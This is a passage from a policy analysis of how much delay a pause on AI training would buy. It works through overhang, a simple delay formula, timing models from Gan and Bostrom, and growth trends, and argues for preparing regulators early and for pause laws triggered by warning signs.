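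The AI Futures Project worries most about overhang under an international agreement, which could leave a huge number of chips unused and lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. It proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for that case, but thinks a domestic slowdown has less need of such a mechanism, partly because the slowdown wouldn't last as long.

### A formula for the delay

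A simple way to put these points together is

delay = *P* × (1 − *f*),

where *P* is the length of the pause and *f* is the share of normal progress that continues during the pause or that companies recover afterwards. If *f* is 0, a six-month pause delays AI by six months. If *f* is 1, it achieves no delay at all.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, and that researchers improve their methods half as fast as usual during a pause. The value of *f* would then depend heavily on what happens to the new chips.

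| After a six-month pause | *f* from computing power | *f* from methods | Total *f* | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies use all their new chips at once | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 months |
| Companies manage to recover half the lost growth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 months |
| A rule keeps training power six months behind | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 months |

In this example, the rule on chips triples the delay without lengthening the pause. A government that could get votes for either a longer pause or lasting limits might do better with the limits.

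### Closing a twelve-month gap

As an illustration, suppose a critical capability, such as the ability to run a major cyberattack without human help, is 18 months away, and a working regulator is 30 months away. Dangerous models would then exist for 12 months before anyone could regulate them properly.

The pause needed to close a gap of *G* months is *G* / (1 − *f*).

| *f* | Gap left after a six-month pause | Pause needed to close the whole gap |
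|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.5 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 24 months |
| 0.75 | 10.5 months | 48 months |

Even in the best of these cases, six months isn't nearly enough. But if the government had started building the regulator 12 months earlier, there would be no gap and no need for a pause. Each month of earlier preparation closes a full month of the gap, while a month of pause closes only part of one. Preparation is also far less disruptive, since it doesn't stop anyone from working.

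The answer changes a great deal if an interim regulator is good enough. If it needed only nine months to start inspecting companies and issuing emergency rules, it would be ready nine months before the critical capability, again without a pause. A pause would matter only if the capability were closer than expected. If the capability were seven months away, the interim regulator would be two months late. A six-month pause with *f* at 0.5 would delay the capability by three months, leaving a month to spare. If the capability were four months away, the same pause would still leave the regulator two months late.

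A six-month pause that yields three months of delay lets a regulator be ready in time only if it would otherwise have been up to three months late. That range is narrow, but a pause can still help a regulator that is further behind, for example by shortening the period without proper oversight from twelve months to nine.

The calculation also assumes that the pause does not speed up the regulator. If the pause led the regulator to open three months earlier, perhaps because experts had more time or ministers felt more pressure, it would close six months of the gap instead of three. Evidence from earlier moratoria gives little reason to count on this.

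### The delay shrinks over time

The formula treats *f* as fixed, but companies don't catch up all at once. The first stronger model after a six-month pause is six months late. Later models are less late, because companies have more computing power at each stage than they would have had without the pause.

Gan models this for an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, the number of chips doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. If a company pauses for *P* months starting in month *z*, the end of the period slips by *D* months, where

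2^((18 + *D*)/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(*z*/12) × (2^(*P*/12) − 1).

The last term is the research the company could have done during the pause and has to make up later. Since research gets faster every month, making it up takes less time than the company lost.

| Pause begins | Delay from a 6-month pause | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.4 months | 5.2 months |
| In month 6 | 3.3 months | 7.0 months |
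| In month 12 | 4.4 months | 9.3 months |

Under the simpler formula, *f* for a six-month pause is about 0.6 if the pause starts at the beginning of the period and 0.26 if it starts in month 12. An early pause gives companies longer to catch up before they reach the most powerful systems.

The figures rest on assumptions that Gan calls judgements, not estimates, and some of them, such as no progress in methods during the pause, probably make the delay look too long. But whenever computing power keeps growing, a pause should still delay the next AI model by much more than it delays models a few generations later. It therefore helps a regulator preparing for the next model more than one preparing for superintelligence.

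Growing computing power also makes a pause between countries harder to keep. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), considers two countries that both stop, with one six months behind the other. If the country behind secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after a year, growth in computing power would cut that to 8.6 months, and after two years to 5.7. Inspectors would therefore have less time to detect a violation the longer the pause lasted.

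In the paper's main example, inspections strong enough to deter cheating remain worth their cost to both countries for about 19 months, or about 32 months if the cost of inspections is halved. The exact figures mean little because the example uses made-up values for what each government would gain, but a six-month pause would end well before inspections stopped being worth their cost.

### How far models move while officials write a rule

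Without a pause, models keep changing while officials write the rule that covers them. Two years is a useful period to consider, since the US rule on human space flight took almost that long.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 30 months | 1.15 times | 1.7 times |
| Computing power used for training | 6 months | 2 times | 16 times |
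| Efficiency of training methods | 8 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| Length of task that models can complete | 4 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |

The figure for training methods comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The estimate is based on language models from 2012 to 2023. Its plausible range is wide, from 5 to 14 months, so methods might improve by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 in six months. Scher and colleagues estimate a threefold improvement each year, or about 1.7 times in six months, which is close to the middle of that range.

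The last row uses the recent trend in METR's time horizons. If the trend held, officials who began writing a rule when models could complete tasks that take a person two days would finish it when models could complete tasks that take about six months. A rule that listed particular tests would probably be useless by then, but one that required companies to store models securely and report incidents would have aged much better.

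None of these measures shows directly how quickly AI is becoming dangerous, and METR's and Epoch AI's findings differ on whether progress has recently sped up.

Forecasts of particular milestones are even less certain. Members of the AI Futures Project, a small team whose members use the same model, each gave a median date for the full automation of software engineering at AI companies, and their answers ranged from 2027 to 2030. That range of about three years is much longer than the few months a short pause might yield. Because nobody knows when the milestone will arrive, a government can't plan a pause around it.

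### Early or late?

In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which would come just before AI becomes dangerous and last slightly less than the lead over rivals. Researchers would then have the most advanced safe models to study. Belrose illustrates why this matters with the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI system to experiment on and, she thinks, their theories achieved very little. In a late 2026 pause, researchers would have far better models than they had then, so the comparison is weak, but they would probably still learn more from the next model than from the current one.

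Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation for a fatal illness. Waiting might make the operation safer, but people die in the meantime. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by stopping ageing. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

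(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Nobody should treat that as a safe level of risk. It follows almost entirely from the enormous number of extra years, and from counting only the people who are alive today.

Bostrom then adds to the model the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. He expects this research to go fastest just after a company has built AGI (roughly, AI with general human-level ability), because researchers can then study the real system. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress for several years after that. In many versions of the model, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it into wide use.

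He also considers safety tests, which let a developer wait longer if the system keeps failing and launch sooner if it passes. This is an argument for ending a pause based on evidence, though the tests would have to be better than today's.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent. Bostrom's position is more cautious than his model implies. In a note on the paper, he says he had also planned to analyse the best timing for minimising existential risk, but left it out for length. Including future generations would probably favour longer delays, because extinction would be a far greater loss and a few years of waiting would matter far less.

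His paper therefore gives only limited support to a short pause on training. The pause he favours begins after a company has AGI, and in many of his scenarios he would speed up the work before that point. He also warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to accept a later pause.

Overhang reduces the harm a pause does as well as the time it gains. Bostrom puts daily deaths from all causes at 170,000, or about 31 million in six months, and superintelligence might have saved many of these people. But if a six-month pause delays AI by only three months, it also delays the benefits by only three months.

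A government that wants time to build a regulator should also prefer a late pause, provided that it starts building the regulator immediately. In Gan's model, a six-month pause yields almost twice as much delay if it begins in month 12 as it does if it begins at the start. The few weeks of very rapid safety progress that Bostrom describes would be long enough to run many experiments but not to pass a law and hire inspectors, so the regulator would need to exist already.

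During a late pause, a more powerful AI model already exists, and somebody could steal or misuse it. Gan calculates that if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because companies later pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly, while a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance. This assumes that training faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, which people who worry about overhang deny. If later safety research is more productive but its results gradually become outdated, the best time to start a pause in one version of Gan's model is about month 9.

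A government might also miss the right moment to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering at AI companies, but warns that people might not agree that this point had been reached until well afterward. Some of its members think starting now would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They all want to try moderate limits immediately, so that companies and officials know how to apply stricter ones later.

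A legislature could deal with part of this problem by passing a law now that lets officials order a pause when a specified warning sign appears. The sign might be a model that does most of an AI company's research, or one that can break into well-defended computer systems. Companies would see either sign first, so the law would also have to make them report it within days.
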